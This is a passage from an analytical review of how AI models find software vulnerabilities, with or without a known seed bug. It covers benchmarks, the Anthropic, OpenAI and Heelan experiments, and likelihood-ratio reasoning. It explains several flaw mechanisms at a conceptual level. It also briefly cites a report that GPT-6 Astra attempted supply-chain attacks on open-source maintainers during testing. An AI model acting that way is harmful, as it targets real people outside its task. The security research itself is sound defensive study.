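| Checked further by agents | 2,125 | 1,485 | 195 |
| With runtime evidence | 644 | 459 | 95 |
| With a working proof of concept | 224 | 40 | 95 |
| Confirmed as exploitable | 62 | 16 | 27 |

Runtime evidence means that the agents observed a crash, a memory-error report, or a sign that data they controlled had reached the dangerous operation. This is much stronger evidence than a model's output alone, because it shows that the faulty behavior can happen. It does not show that an attacker could cause it in a normal installation, since a test might call a function with input that the rest of the program would never pass to it. It also does not show that the flaw was unknown or that the maintainers agree it is a flaw. Wu and colleagues treat disclosure as a separate process, and their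 counts do not include maintainers' verdicts.

The agents rejected 1,099 of the 2,125 reports they checked. Another 382 seemed plausible from the code but had no runtime evidence. If every report with runtime evidence is real, precision was between 30% and 48%, depending on how many of the 382 are real. These figures exclude another 808 reports that are still waiting to be tested.

### Flaws that the rules cannot describe

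Wu and colleagues exclude one-off design flaws, configuration errors, and vulnerabilities that require reasoning about a whole program. A rule needs a recognizable operation to search for, and these flaws may not have one.

In their test on wolfSSL, for example, one flaw was that the library could reuse a nonce, a number in some encryption methods that must never repeat under the same key. Each call to the encryption function can look correct on its own, and the mistake appears only when successive calls are compared. None of BugStone-E2E's rules described this flaw, and none of the three general-purpose systems found it either.

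Those systems found 8 of the 64 wolfSSL vulnerabilities that BugStone-E2E missed with both of the models it used, so searching by rule does not replace a general search. BugStone-E2E's lead on that test may also be overstated. Its rules come from CVEs published up to 2026, and some of the wolfSSL flaws have 2026 CVE numbers, so a few rules may derive from fixes for the same flaws it was tested on.

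The results also vary from one scan to the next. Wu and colleagues scanned the old version of Pillow ten times with the same small model, gpt-5-mini. Each run reported between 125 and 147 places, but only 56 of the 243 different places reported appeared in all ten runs. A typical run found one of the 21 vulnerabilities that became public later, and the ten runs together found four. At $161 per run, each of the four cost about $400 to find, though some of the other reports may also be real.

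Larger models did not report more places. GPT-5.5 reported 127 in a single run that cost about $900, while gpt-5-mini averaged 134. Nobody ran the Pillow reports to check them, so GPT-5.5 may still have been more accurate.

### Comparing the systems

The four model-based systems differ in how far they search from the seed and in how their developers checked the results:

| | Where it looks for variants | Share of reports that were real | Model cost | Best evidence |
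|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNighter | Elsewhere in Linux | 68% | $0.24 per patch | Developers confirmed 77 bugs |
| DNA | Elsewhere in React, in its main example | Not reported | Not reported | One candidate confirmed as technically valid |
| InfraScope | Mostly other programs with a similar purpose | 77% | About $9 for the whole test, at DeepSeek's official prices | Maintainers acknowledged 11 flaws |
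| BugStone-E2E | Any program in a language its rules cover | 30–48% of those checked | $161 for one scan of Pillow | 62 flaws confirmed as exploitable in its own tests |

The precision figures are not directly comparable. Yang and colleagues counted bugs, many of which had little effect on security, while Dong and colleagues counted only what they judged to be possible vulnerabilities. BugStone-E2E's range depends on what its agents were able to trigger. InfraScope searched only programs chosen for their resemblance to the original, so its high precision does not mean that distant variants are easy to recognize.

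The number of new finds per seed varies even more. MVP found 97 new vulnerabilities from 25,377 patches, about one for every 260. KNighter found 92 bugs from 161 patches, roughly one for every two. InfraScope found three per known bug, but its seeds were chosen because they looked promising. BugStone-E2E confirmed one exploitable flaw for every 44 fixes behind its rules, though many of its reports still await testing. The yield depends heavily on which fix is used, how much code is searched, and whether any bug counts as a find or only a working attack does.

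## What do agents find when nobody hands them a known bug?

In February 2026, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.6 along with a report on how well it found vulnerabilities in open-source software. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues put the model in a simulated computer with the latest version of each project, standard utilities, debuggers and fuzzers. They gave it no seed and no special instructions for using the tools. The model found more than 500 confirmed high-severity vulnerabilities. The report describes three of them, including a variant that the model found by choosing its own seed.

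### Ghostscript, OpenSC and CGIF

Opus 4.6 looked for bugs in Ghostscript, a program that processes PostScript and PDF files, by fuzzing it and then reading its code, but found nothing significant. It then read the commit history and quickly found a commit that looked like a security fix. According to Cyber Security News, the commit made the font-handling code check that data would fit in the memory reserved for it. The model inferred that the code had been vulnerable without this check. It searched for other calls to the same function and found one in `gdevpsfx.c` that lacked the check. It then built a file that crashed Ghostscript.

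In the ten-slot program, this would be like protecting `from_menu` and overlooking `from_file`. The model started from a particular fix and found the same omission elsewhere, so this was variant analysis even by a strict definition. Unlike Big Sleep in the SQLite experiment, the model chose the commit itself, and the bug it found was closely related to the one the commit fixed. Recognizing a useful fix in a long history takes skill, but the model could do it only because it had the history to read.

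OpenSC, which works with smart cards, went the same way at first, with fuzzing and reading both failing. This time, the model searched for calls to functions that programmers often misuse. It found a place that used `strcat` several times in a row. This function adds one piece of text to the end of another without checking that there is room. An invented example shows the danger:

```
char path[100];
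strcpy(path, folder);
strcat(path, "/");
strcat(path, name);      /* may run past the end */
```

Fuzzers had rarely reached the vulnerable line because the program runs it only when many conditions hold. The model found the flaw without an earlier OpenSC bug to work from. C programmers have known for decades that `strcat` is risky, but the flaw would count as a variant only under a definition as loose as CSET's.

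The flaw in CGIF, a library for GIF images, was subtler. Its code relied on the assumption that compressed data is always smaller than the original. GIF files use a compression method called LZW, which builds a table of color sequences as it goes and replaces each repeated sequence with a short token. When the table reaches its fixed maximum size, the encoder adds a "clear" token and starts a new table.

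If no sequence in an image repeats, the encoder outputs one token per pixel and saves no space. When the table fills up, the clear token makes the output longer than the input, and CGIF writes past the end of the memory it set aside. The model found this flaw by reasoning about LZW and produced a working proof of concept. A fuzzer could run every line and branch of CGIF without triggering the flaw, because triggering it requires a very specific sequence of operations.

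Carlini and colleagues chose these examples to show what language models can do that other tools can't, so one in three is not an estimate of the share of the 500 finds that began with an old fix. They also concentrated on memory corruption because crashes are easy to confirm, so their search left out flaws that let a program keep running normally.

Two weeks later, Malcolm (2026), in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, noted that none of the three flaws appeared to have a CVE number and that the OpenSC and Ghostscript fixes had not yet been released. Malcolm wondered whether the maintainers disagreed about how significant the flaws were. But all three projects had committed fixes, so there is little doubt that the bugs are real.

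### New bugs found while reproducing old ones

*CyberGym* can be used to compare agents that are given a known bug with agents that are not. In its main task, an agent gets an old version of a program and a short description of a vulnerability in it, which a model wrote by rewording the commit message for the fix. The agent has to write an input that crashes the old version but not the patched one.

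Across the whole evaluation, 759 of the agents' inputs crashed the patched version. These count as failures on the benchmark, but a crash after a fix means that the fix is incomplete or the program has another bug. The benchmark's developers reran the inputs on the latest version of each program, and 35 still caused a crash. After removing duplicates, they had nine previously unreported vulnerabilities, which had been in the code for at least 969 days on average.

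They also found 18 incomplete fixes by comparing the crashes before and after each patch. Only one affected the latest version, so the other 17 are evidence about past patches rather than new finds.

The agents found these bugs while trying to trigger the one in the description, not while looking for variants. But the description had pointed them to a part of the program where someone had already found at least one serious bug, so these finds are more like the result of auditing an affected component than of searching a program with no leads.

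In a separate experiment, agents received only the current code of 431 projects, containing 1,748 programs to test, and instructions to find any vulnerability. GPT-5 triggered 56 crashes and GPT-4.1 triggered 16. People traced these to 25 new vulnerabilities, which with the other nine make up *CyberGym*'s total of 34:

| How the agents found them | New vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| While trying to reproduce a known bug | 9 |
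| Open-ended search, GPT-5 only | 18 |
| Open-ended search, GPT-4.1 only | 3 |
| Open-ended search, both models | 4 |
| Total | 34 |

About three-quarters of the total came from agents with no known bug to work on. The reproduction runs used old code and aimed at old flaws, so anything new they found was a by-product, and this doesn't mean that a known bug is a hindrance.

### Do the two abilities rise together?

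The benchmark's developers argue that skill at reproducing known bugs reliably predicts skill at finding new ones. GPT-5 found 22 new vulnerabilities, while GPT-4.1 found 7. GPT-5 also had a higher success rate at reproducing known bugs, with 22.0% on a sample of 300 tasks compared with about 9.4% for GPT-4.1 on the full benchmark.

That compares only two models, so there would be an even chance that the same model did better at both even if the abilities were unrelated. It also concerns reproduction, not variant analysis.

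On the same benchmark, GPT-4.1 triggered the target bug in only 3.5% of cases when it was not given the bug's description. This understates its ability to find bugs in general, because an agent that crashed the program through some other flaw got no credit. Even so, in a single attempt without the description, GPT-4.1 would have missed most of the bugs it could reproduce with it.

Reproduction scores have since risen considerably. In 2026, CyberMaterial reported 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. The best models now fail only about one task in seven, so the benchmark can't do much to distinguish them, whatever it once indicated about open-ended discovery.

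Evidence from Anthropic's models suggests that related security skills can develop at different times. In early 2026, Opus 4.6 was finding hundreds of serious vulnerabilities but almost always failed to build an exploit on its own. From flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, it produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, so a test of exploitation would have badly underestimated its ability to find bugs. Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times when Anthropic reran the experiment.

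### The bug that o3 was not told about

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, May 2025) describes using OpenAI's o3 model to find a new flaw in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. A program sent o3 some code and instructions, and o3 replied with a report, with no agent or tools involved.

At the time, Heelan was only testing whether o3 could find a bug he had already found by hand in ksmbd, CVE-2025-37778. The bug is that when a user logs in again on an existing session, the server may free the memory that holds the user's details and then keep using it, an error called a use-after-free.

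The prompt did not mention the known bug, but Heelan's knowledge of it shaped what o3 received:

- He told o3 to look for use-after-free bugs.
- He gave it the code that handles login requests, following function calls three levels deep because that was how far one had to go to understand the bug.
- He added the code that receives requests and closes connections, and a summary of how ksmbd works and how an attacker might approach it.

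This came to about 3,300 lines. In 100 runs, o3 found the known bug 8 times and made 28 false reports. In most of the other runs, it reported no bug. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the bug 3 times in 100 runs, and the older Sonnet 3.5 never found it.

Heelan then made the test harder by including the code for every type of request, about 12,000 lines in all. This time o3 found the known bug in only 1 of 100 runs. But another run produced a report of a similar bug that Heelan had not known about, in the code for logging off:

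```
if (sess->user) {
    ksmbd_free_user(sess->user);
    sess->user = NULL;
}
```

The server allows two connections to share a session. If one logs off while the other is handling a request, the logoff frees the memory holding the user's details, but the other connection keeps using it.

The second bug is easy to recognize as a variant of the first because both involve the same data, the same kind of mistake and the same source file. But o3 had no report or fix to work from, and the original flaw was unmarked in the code it received. It got two things a seed would supply, the type of mistake and a short list of places to look, but not the bug they came from.

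A search is not necessarily open-ended just because the model was not shown the bug. A person who has just studied a bug tends to choose code and instructions that suit it, even without meaning to. Heelan did not run the test without naming a bug type, so nobody knows how much that hint mattered. Giving o3 nearly four times as much code reduced its success rate on the known bug from 8% to 1%.

The new bug also exposed a mistake in Heelan's fix for the old one. He had proposed setting `sess->user` to `NULL` after freeing it, but the log-off code already did that and was still vulnerable, because the other connection could use the freed memory before `sess->user` became `NULL`. Heelan went back over o3's earlier reports and found the same error in some and a description of the problem in others.

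Heelan estimated about one useful report for every 50 that were noise. An expert checking one file could tolerate that ratio, but current models do much better.

### Mythos Preview and a one-paragraph prompt

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview far less direction than o3 received. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The model worked in a container with the program and its source code but no internet connection, so it could not look up recent bug reports.

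To stop hundreds of runs from finding the same bug, Anthropic asked each one to concentrate on a different file. Claude first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug, and the runs started with the highest rated. Each run was therefore told where to look, but based on Claude's guess rather than a known bug. At the end, another copy of Claude checked whether each reported bug was real and important.

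The oldest bug Anthropic has described from this work is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw lets an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answers connections over TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic.

TCP numbers the data it sends. A receiver can report which stretches have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps between them. For each new report, OpenBSD checked that the end of the stretch was in the valid range but did not check the start. This incomplete check resembles the one in the ten-slot program and was harmless by itself.

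The harm came from how OpenBSD compared TCP's numbers, which wrap around to zero like the hours on a clock. One number counts as earlier than another if it comes first by the shorter way around. Suppose a hole starts at 12 on the clock and the latest data received is at 2. An attacker can send a start value of 7, which is five hours before 12 and five hours after 2, so it counts as both earlier than the start of the hole and later than all the data received so far. The first comparison makes OpenBSD delete the hole, and the second makes it add a new one to the end of the list. If the deleted hole was the only one, there is no list left to add to, and the system crashes.

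No single line in this code looks wrong, so a search for risky function calls would probably have missed the bug. To find it, the model had to combine a missing check, a comparison that fails for extreme values and a list that could become empty.

Anthropic ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times for under $20,000. The run that found this bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. The runs also produced several dozen other findings. If there were around 40, each cost about $500, which is similar to the $400 per vulnerability for the four that BugStone-E2E found in Pillow. The comparison is rough because the findings differ in severity and in how thoroughly people have checked them.

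Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in how the video library FFmpeg decodes H.264, a common video format. FFmpeg divides each frame into numbered slices and marks unused positions in a table with the value 65,535. An attacker can build a frame with so many slices that one is numbered 65,535, and FFmpeg then treats an unused position as part of that slice. Carlini and colleagues do not consider the flaw critical and think it would be hard to exploit.

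### An older bug that the model may have known

A third find, in the FreeBSD operating system, is harder to classify. Mythos Preview scanned hundreds of files over several hours and found a way for anyone on the internet to take full control of a FreeBSD machine that shares files over NFS, a network file system. It then wrote the exploit without further help.

In *rpcsec_gss*, the FreeBSD developer markj (2026) traced the vulnerability to the function `svc_rpc_gss_validate`. It copied up to 400 bytes of an incoming message into a fixed space with room for only 96, without checking that they would fit.

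MIT Kerberos, a widely used login system, once had a very similar flaw. Debian's *CVE-2007-3999* describes how a long string in a message could overflow a fixed space in memory in `svcauth_gss_validate`, a function in an implementation of the same security protocol. FreeBSD's flaw is 17 years old, so it appeared about two years after the Kerberos flaw became public.

Going by those descriptions, the FreeBSD bug looks like the same mistake as the Kerberos flaw, in another program. A person who remembered the Kerberos flaw and checked FreeBSD for it would be doing variant analysis. Mythos Preview's training data may have included a description of the Kerberos flaw, but it is unclear whether the model used it. The bug is also simple enough to find without knowing about the earlier flaw, by reading the function and checking whether the data fits.

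Carlini and colleagues prefer to test models on zero-days because a model cannot have memorized a bug that nobody knew about. The model therefore could not have recalled the FreeBSD bug itself, but it could have recalled a close relative. A model that has read much of the public record of vulnerabilities can still use known bugs to guide its search when the prompt includes none.

### Checking the totals

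Anthropic compared models more systematically on about a thousand open-source projects. Each model got one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points (places where a program accepts input). Anthropic graded the worst crash the model could cause on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control over what the program does next.

| Severity of crash | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | About 250–275 | 595 |
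| Level 3 | 1 | A handful, including level 4 |
| Level 5 | 0 | 10 |

Neither model was given a known bug, so the difference in results comes from the models themselves. From one model to the other, basic crashes roughly doubled and the most serious results rose from none to ten, all on fully patched programs.

The totals from wider use are much larger. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects, found by Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Outside security firms had confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, but those were only about one in six of the nearly 38,000 candidates. More than 3,200 of the reports went straight to maintainers without an outside check. Developers had patched 629 of the reported flaws. This is the most reliable figure, though it lags because patches take time.

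The confirmed 94.2% includes real bugs that somebody had already reported. VulnCheck's *Anthropic Glasswing receipts* lists 18 findings that developers had patched before Anthropic told them. The severity ratings are also uncertain. Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating on 89% of 198 reports, but Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* examined eight findings that the model had rated critical, and only one kept that rating. Maintainers of Temporal, a system for running business processes, rated one of the eight as low because an attacker would first need an internal credential.

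Results also vary a lot between targets. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* notes that Mythos Preview found only one low-severity bug in cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. Mozilla credited it with finding 271 of the security bugs fixed in Firefox 150. According to the security firm Penligent, Mozilla's work also involved custom test programs, existing fuzzing and human review, so that figure does not show what the model finds from a one-paragraph prompt.

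Some skeptics point out that cheaper models can identify the same bugs as Mythos Preview. Heelan's two experiments suggest that the strength of this evidence depends on how much code those models had to search. The internet company Cloudflare tested Mythos Preview on 50 of its own code repositories, and CyberScoop reports that older models could spot many of the same bugs but often could not prove they were exploitable. On that evidence, part of Mythos Preview's advantage is in confirming bugs it has already spotted.

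Anthropic's public list includes CVE-2026-5446, a nonce-reuse flaw in wolfSSL. It appears to be the same flaw that none of BugStone-E2E's rules described, so it bears on the limits of searching by rule.

### GPT-6 Astra

Later in 2026, OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra could build exploits for 20 recent, serious vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 engine. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model also discovered two zero-days and used them as part of an attack. These two finds are not good evidence of open-ended discovery because, as in CyberGym's reproduction runs, the model was given a known bug in the same program to work on. They are more impressive than CyberGym's accidental crashes in one respect, because Astra used the flaws it found.

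The security testing firm Irregular gave Astra a set of difficult attack tasks called FrontierCyber. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found several zero-days in real products during these tasks, including in widely used software and mobile devices. One was a memory-corruption flaw in a popular open-source database, which Astra exploited to run its own code on the server. Irregular is withholding technical details because some of the flaws may still be unpatched, so outsiders cannot yet compare them with earlier bugs.

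OpenAI rates Astra's security capability as "Critical", but that rating doesn't show whether Astra can find new vulnerabilities without starting from a known bug. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that a model can qualify either by finding and exploiting zero-days in well-protected systems by itself, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal.

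### What each model had to work with

| Search | Instructions | Access to past bugs or fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 on open-source projects | No special instructions | Commit history, at least for Ghostscript |
| CyberGym, reproduction | Trigger the described bug | A description based on the fix |
| CyberGym, open-ended | Find any vulnerability | No bug description or fix |
| o3 on ksmbd | Find use-after-free bugs in the selected code | No report or fix, but the known bug guided the choice of code |
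| Mythos Preview on OpenBSD, FFmpeg and FreeBSD | Find a vulnerability, concentrating on one file | Probably the commit history |
| GPT-6 Astra on V8 | Exploit known bugs | The known bugs themselves |
| GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber | Complete the attack tasks | Unclear |

The entry for Mythos Preview is an inference. Carlini and colleagues used the same basic setup as in their earlier searches, and the setup for the Ghostscript search included the commit history.

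The public records of individual finds do not fill this gap. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what the company records about each find, including the project, the type of bug, its location, technical details and steps to reproduce it, but the list has no field for what led the model to the bug.

In spring 2026, Anthropic's searches found another six serious memory flaws in Ghostscript, which Trail of Bits confirmed and wrote patches for. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-QA1CT79B · ghostscript* gives the file and line number of each. Two are in code that interprets fonts, the same general area as the flaw that Opus 4.6 had found through the commit history. The model could have found these two by starting from that earlier fix, from some other fix, or by reading the file without starting from a known bug.

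## Does finding variants show that a model can discover vulnerabilities unaided?

A model given a known vulnerability as a seed may find a real flaw that the maintainers did not know about. This does not by itself show that the same model could find such flaws if it were given only a program.

To conclude that a model that finds variants can also discover vulnerabilities unaided, we also have to assume that it could have supplied whatever the seed contributed, or done without it. "Can discover" also has to mean something like "can discover at a price somebody would pay", because even a fuzzer that produces random bytes will eventually crash many programs.

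### When the find is far from the seed

Variant analysis and open-ended discovery require much of the same work. In both, the model has to read unfamiliar code, form a theory about how it could fail, and build an input that makes it fail. The model cannot have memorized the answer in either case, because the vulnerability is a zero-day.

Finding a variant looks like the strongest evidence that a model can discover vulnerabilities unaided when the new bug has little in common with the known one. *Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) describes a good example. Its system, AFuzz, gives an agent a past bug, and the agent works out the root cause and looks for the same cause elsewhere. Park and Yun ran AFuzz on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, using Claude Opus 4.6.

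The seed was a flaw in Maglev, one of several compilers that V8 uses to turn scripts into machine code. Maglev stored the number of inputs to an operation in 16 bits, which can hold nothing above 65,535. A script could exceed that limit with a function that had about 65,000 local variables. AFuzz found the same mistake in Turboshaft, a separate compiler with different code. The attack on Turboshaft does not even use JavaScript. It uses WebAssembly, a low-level language that browsers also run, and contains two jump tables with 33,000 entries each, all leading to the same point:

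```
33,000 + 33,000 = 66,000 inputs
66,000 stored in 16 bits  ->  464
```

Later stages of the compiler rely on the wrong count and can touch memory they should not. The report earned an $11,000 bounty.

The agent could learn from the seed that V8's developers sometimes give these counts too little space. It still had to find another such place and a completely different way to push the count over the limit. Those two tasks are most of what an open-ended search would have required. The bug was not obvious from the seed, either. Google's Big Sleep had discovered the Maglev flaw, but nobody reported the one in Turboshaft until AFuzz found it.

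AFuzz also used bugs in V8 to find bugs in other companies' browsers. Starting from 100 V8 seeds for each engine, it found 5 bugs in Firefox's JavaScript engine, one of them already reported, and 14 in Safari's.

The less a new vulnerability resembles the seed, the known vulnerability the model was given, the stronger the evidence that the model can find vulnerabilities unaided, because the seed explains less of the success. Big Sleep's SQLite find is an extreme case. It is evidence of open-ended ability because it was hardly a variant, and the seed may have done little more than start the agent reading in a certain area.

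### The comparison with human researchers

Human experts also find bugs by studying old ones, which doesn't mean they can't find bugs any other way. Stone (2022), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, gives an example from Apple's operating systems. Tielei Wang and Xinru Chi studied a flaw that attackers had used in 2020 and found a close variant in December 2020. Attackers were exploiting the same variant in 2021.

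But the comparison with human researchers is limited because a model's skills can be much more uneven. We trust that an experienced researcher could find other bugs because we usually know about their other work, and because people who are good at one part of this job tend to be good at the rest. Opus 4.6, by contrast, found hundreds of serious vulnerabilities at a time when it could almost never exploit one. If all of a model's public finds are variants, we can't tell from them whether it is similarly uneven, much better at following leads than at finding them.

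### If every bug is a variant of something

CSET argues more generally that most of the flaws people discover each year are variants or instances of known patterns, and that new classes of vulnerability are uncommon. Even if language models mostly reflect what they have read, as critics complain, that can be a strength in this field. On this view, a model that is good at finding variants is already good at most of what vulnerability discovery involves.

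CSET gives no figures, but Stone's review of 2021 supports the point. Attackers used 58 zero-days that year, and Stone considered only two novel. Even those stood out for how attackers exploited them. One was a classic integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for the space reserved for it.

In a comment under *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting Zero-Days* (2026), a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, Clive Robinson objected that Opus 4.6 had found only new instances of existing classes of vulnerability. Stenberg, the lead developer of cURL, writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that he has also not seen an AI report a new kind of vulnerability, but that AI tools find more problems than any earlier tools did. Nearly all the zero-days that attackers used in 2021 would also fail a test that required a new kind of vulnerability.

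CSET's argument, taken to its limit, has the same problem as its loose definition of "variant". Almost every discovery would count as a variant, so it would make no sense to ask whether a model can discover vulnerabilities unaided.

Answering this question requires separating general knowledge of bug types from a specific seed in the target. Knowing that C programmers often forget to check slot numbers is general knowledge, and it applies to any C program. The fix to `save` is information about one program, and somebody has to supply it or find it. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, Thomas and Erin Ptacek (2026) write that a frontier model already contains the complete library of documented bug classes before anyone gives it any text. The model has this general knowledge with or without a seed, so the knowledge can't distinguish the two kinds of search.

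Many more bugs are of a known type than are variants of a particular known bug, even allowing for variants that nobody recognized. Nearly every zero-day used in real attacks in 2021 was of a known type, but Google counted only 17 of the 41 in 2022 as variants of particular earlier bugs.

A useful test is whether the model would still have a piece of information if the target had no earlier fixes, bug reports or CVEs. If so, the information is general knowledge rather than a seed. By this test, a memory of the old Kerberos flaw would count as general knowledge that Mythos Preview brought to FreeBSD, even though it concerns a specific bug. The Ghostscript find is a mixed case because Opus 4.6 worked without human help but relied on the project's history.

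### The choice of where to look

The main argument against inferring unaided discovery from variant finds is that starting from a known vulnerability removes much of the choice of where to look, and Glazunov and Brand consider that choice a large part of security research. A model might be excellent at judging whether one function contains a particular mistake but hopeless at choosing which of 50,000 functions to examine, and its success at finding variants would not reveal that weakness.

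One reply is that a model doesn't have to choose where to look. The Ptaceks describe how Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic searched for vulnerabilities with Opus 4.6, using one run per source file and a second run to check each report. Anthropic later did much the same with Mythos Preview, but Carlini's short script went through every file without ranking them. According to the Ptaceks, almost all the reports that passed this check were correct. So at least for this model, choosing where to look was partly a matter of cost.

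Park and Yun tried to measure how much seeds help by running AFuzz on V8 with and without known bugs as seeds. They tested three settings for how much the model reasons and spent about $1,000 on each run. For the runs without seeds, they removed the stage that analyzes the known bug and told the agent to look for bugs in the same parts of V8.

| Reasoning effort | With seeds: real bugs | With seeds: false reports | Without seeds: real bugs | Without seeds: false reports |
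|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Low | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

This experiment tests the inference more directly than BugStone's, because the agent had to search a large program rather than judge one function. Taken at face value, the results show that the model could find bugs without a seed but found four to five times as many per dollar with one.

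The counts are too small to rely on. If seeds made no difference, a split at least as uneven as nine to two would still happen about one time in 15. The counts are also compatible with seeds giving a more than fortyfold advantage.

The experiment may also have understated how well unaided search can work. At high effort, the agent without seeds made only two long attempts, at about $500 each, while the seeded version worked through 39 bugs at about $25 each. The agent also repeated itself more often without seeds. AFuzz records which theories it has tried at which locations, and 73–81% of proposed theories passed its check for repeats without seeds, compared with 92–99% with them.

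Part of the benefit of the seeds may therefore have come from spreading out the search. Carlini's script gets some of that benefit from a list of file names, which every project has. Park and Yun did not test giving each run a different file. The seeds were also not the only factor. When Park and Yun gave a single agent the work of all four AFuzz stages, still with seeds, the number of bugs at high effort rose from 3 to 8 at the same cost.

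### Bugs with no earlier relative

Some vulnerabilities can't be found from a known bug because there is no related bug to start from. The 24 zero-days that Google did not count as variants probably include many of these. The CGIF flaw, which depended on how a compression method behaves, had no obvious related bug, and BugStone-E2E leaves out one-off design flaws. Even if a model found every variant of the known bugs it was given, that would not show it can find vulnerabilities like these.

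The Ptaceks discussed their forecast with several veteran researchers. The one they consider the smartest agreed that agents would produce working zero-days in nearly everything, but saw these as variations on well-documented themes. Many techniques have never been published, and this researcher thought it was not yet clear whether agents could work them out.

It is fairly plausible that a model that finds variants could also find some vulnerabilities without starting from a known one, since so many bugs are of familiar types. But finding variants is very weak evidence that the model could find the whole range of vulnerabilities that expert humans can.

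### How far one result should move an estimate

We can make this more precise with a likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of a piece of evidence. To get it, we take the probability of a result if a claim is true and divide it by the probability of the same result if the claim is false. The ratio then updates the odds:

```
odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio
```

Suppose we start out 50% confident that a particular model can find vulnerabilities without a seed at a reasonable cost. We test the model on a program that we know contains a findable bug, and allow it plenty of runs. The percentages in this example are invented.

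| Result of the test | Probability if the model can work unaided | Probability if it cannot | Likelihood ratio | New estimate that it can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with a seed | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 61% |
| Fails with a seed | 5% | 40% | 0.125 | 11% |
| Succeeds without a seed | 50% | 2% | 25 | 96% |
| Fails without a seed | 50% | 98% | 0.51 | 34% |

Success with a seed raises the estimate only from 50% to 61%, because the seed provides what the weaker model can't work out itself, so both kinds of model often pass. Failure with a seed lowers the estimate to 11%, because a model that can't find a bug even with a close relative to work from is unlikely to find one with less help. Without a seed, success is far more informative than failure.

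Finding a variant is stronger evidence that a model can discover vulnerabilities unaided when the seed gives less help. For a distant variant like the one in Turboshaft, we might suppose that 80% of models with this ability would succeed, but only 20% of models without it. Success would then be four times as likely for a model with the ability, and would raise the estimated probability that the model has it from 50% to 80%.

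Failure with a seed is strong evidence that a model is weak only if a capable model would nearly always succeed, and a capable model may well fail in a single run. Park and Yun reran the seeds behind 21 bugs that AFuzz had found, five times each. Their best setup rediscovered the bug in only 32 of 105 runs and missed 6 of the 21 bugs every time. If a capable model succeeds in 30% of runs and a weaker one in 15%, one failed run lowers the probability that a model is the capable one only from 50% to 45%.

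The setup can also cause a failure. At its lowest effort setting, Opus 4.6 found nothing from 100 V8 seeds when one agent did all the work, although the same model had done well on other projects without seeds. Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 also found nothing from 100 seeds, but it often stopped early because it wrote its commands in the wrong format. In ordinary use, nobody knows whether a variant exists. AFuzz found 40 bugs in V8, including three duplicates, from about 750 seeds, so roughly 19 seeds in 20 led to nothing, and most of those failures are not evidence of a weakness in the model.

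### Failures that nobody publishes

Park and Yun reported how many seeds they used, but many announcements, like Project Zero's on the SQLite find, describe only the success.

This can make the evidence nearly worthless. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a strong model has a 10% chance of finding a bug from any one seed and a weak model has a 1% chance. If each gets one seed, the strong model is ten times as likely to succeed. But if each gets 300 seeds, the weak model has a 95% chance of at least one success, and the strong model is almost certain to have one. An announcement that the model found a new vulnerability would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.05, so it would be very weak evidence that the model is strong.

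Open-ended searches, such as the thousand runs on OpenBSD, can also produce lucky finds, but Anthropic did report the number of runs and their total cost. Lbath and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses AI to find vulnerabilities publish how many targets and reports each result came from.

### What counts as pointing

Lbath and colleagues' survey rates how independently AI systems have carried out different parts of vulnerability research. They define discovery as reporting weaknesses that prove to be real vulnerabilities "without being pointed to a candidate". The system's input can be source code, a compiled program or a running service. Their scale of autonomy has six levels:

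| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| A0 | Contributes nothing to the task |
| A1 | Advises a person, who performs every action |
| A2 | Carries out specific steps that a person sets |
| A3 | Plans and runs the whole task, but a person prepares each target or helps when it gets stuck |
| A4 | Completes the task on a given target with no human help |
| A5 | Chooses its own targets and works across many of them over long periods |

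A system reaches a level only if most of its results are correct. A person can check the results afterwards without lowering the grade.

Lbath and colleagues name Big Sleep and Vulnhuntr, a tool from the company Protect AI, as among the first agents to reach A3, in 2024. But they cite only Vulnhuntr for that step in their dated list of evidence, so their timeline does not depend on how one classifies the SQLite find.

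The definition doesn't make clear whether giving a model a seed commit counts as pointing it to the bug. Lbath and colleagues use "candidate" for a suspected weakness with a location, which a system can then confirm or reject. Commit 1976c3f7 does not fit that description, because the bug Big Sleep found was in a different function. Big Sleep's search was therefore discovery if the definition is read literally. That reading is less convincing the closer the seed is to the bug that is found. For example, someone who shows a model the fix to `save` and asks for similar mistakes has very nearly pointed it to `save_label`.

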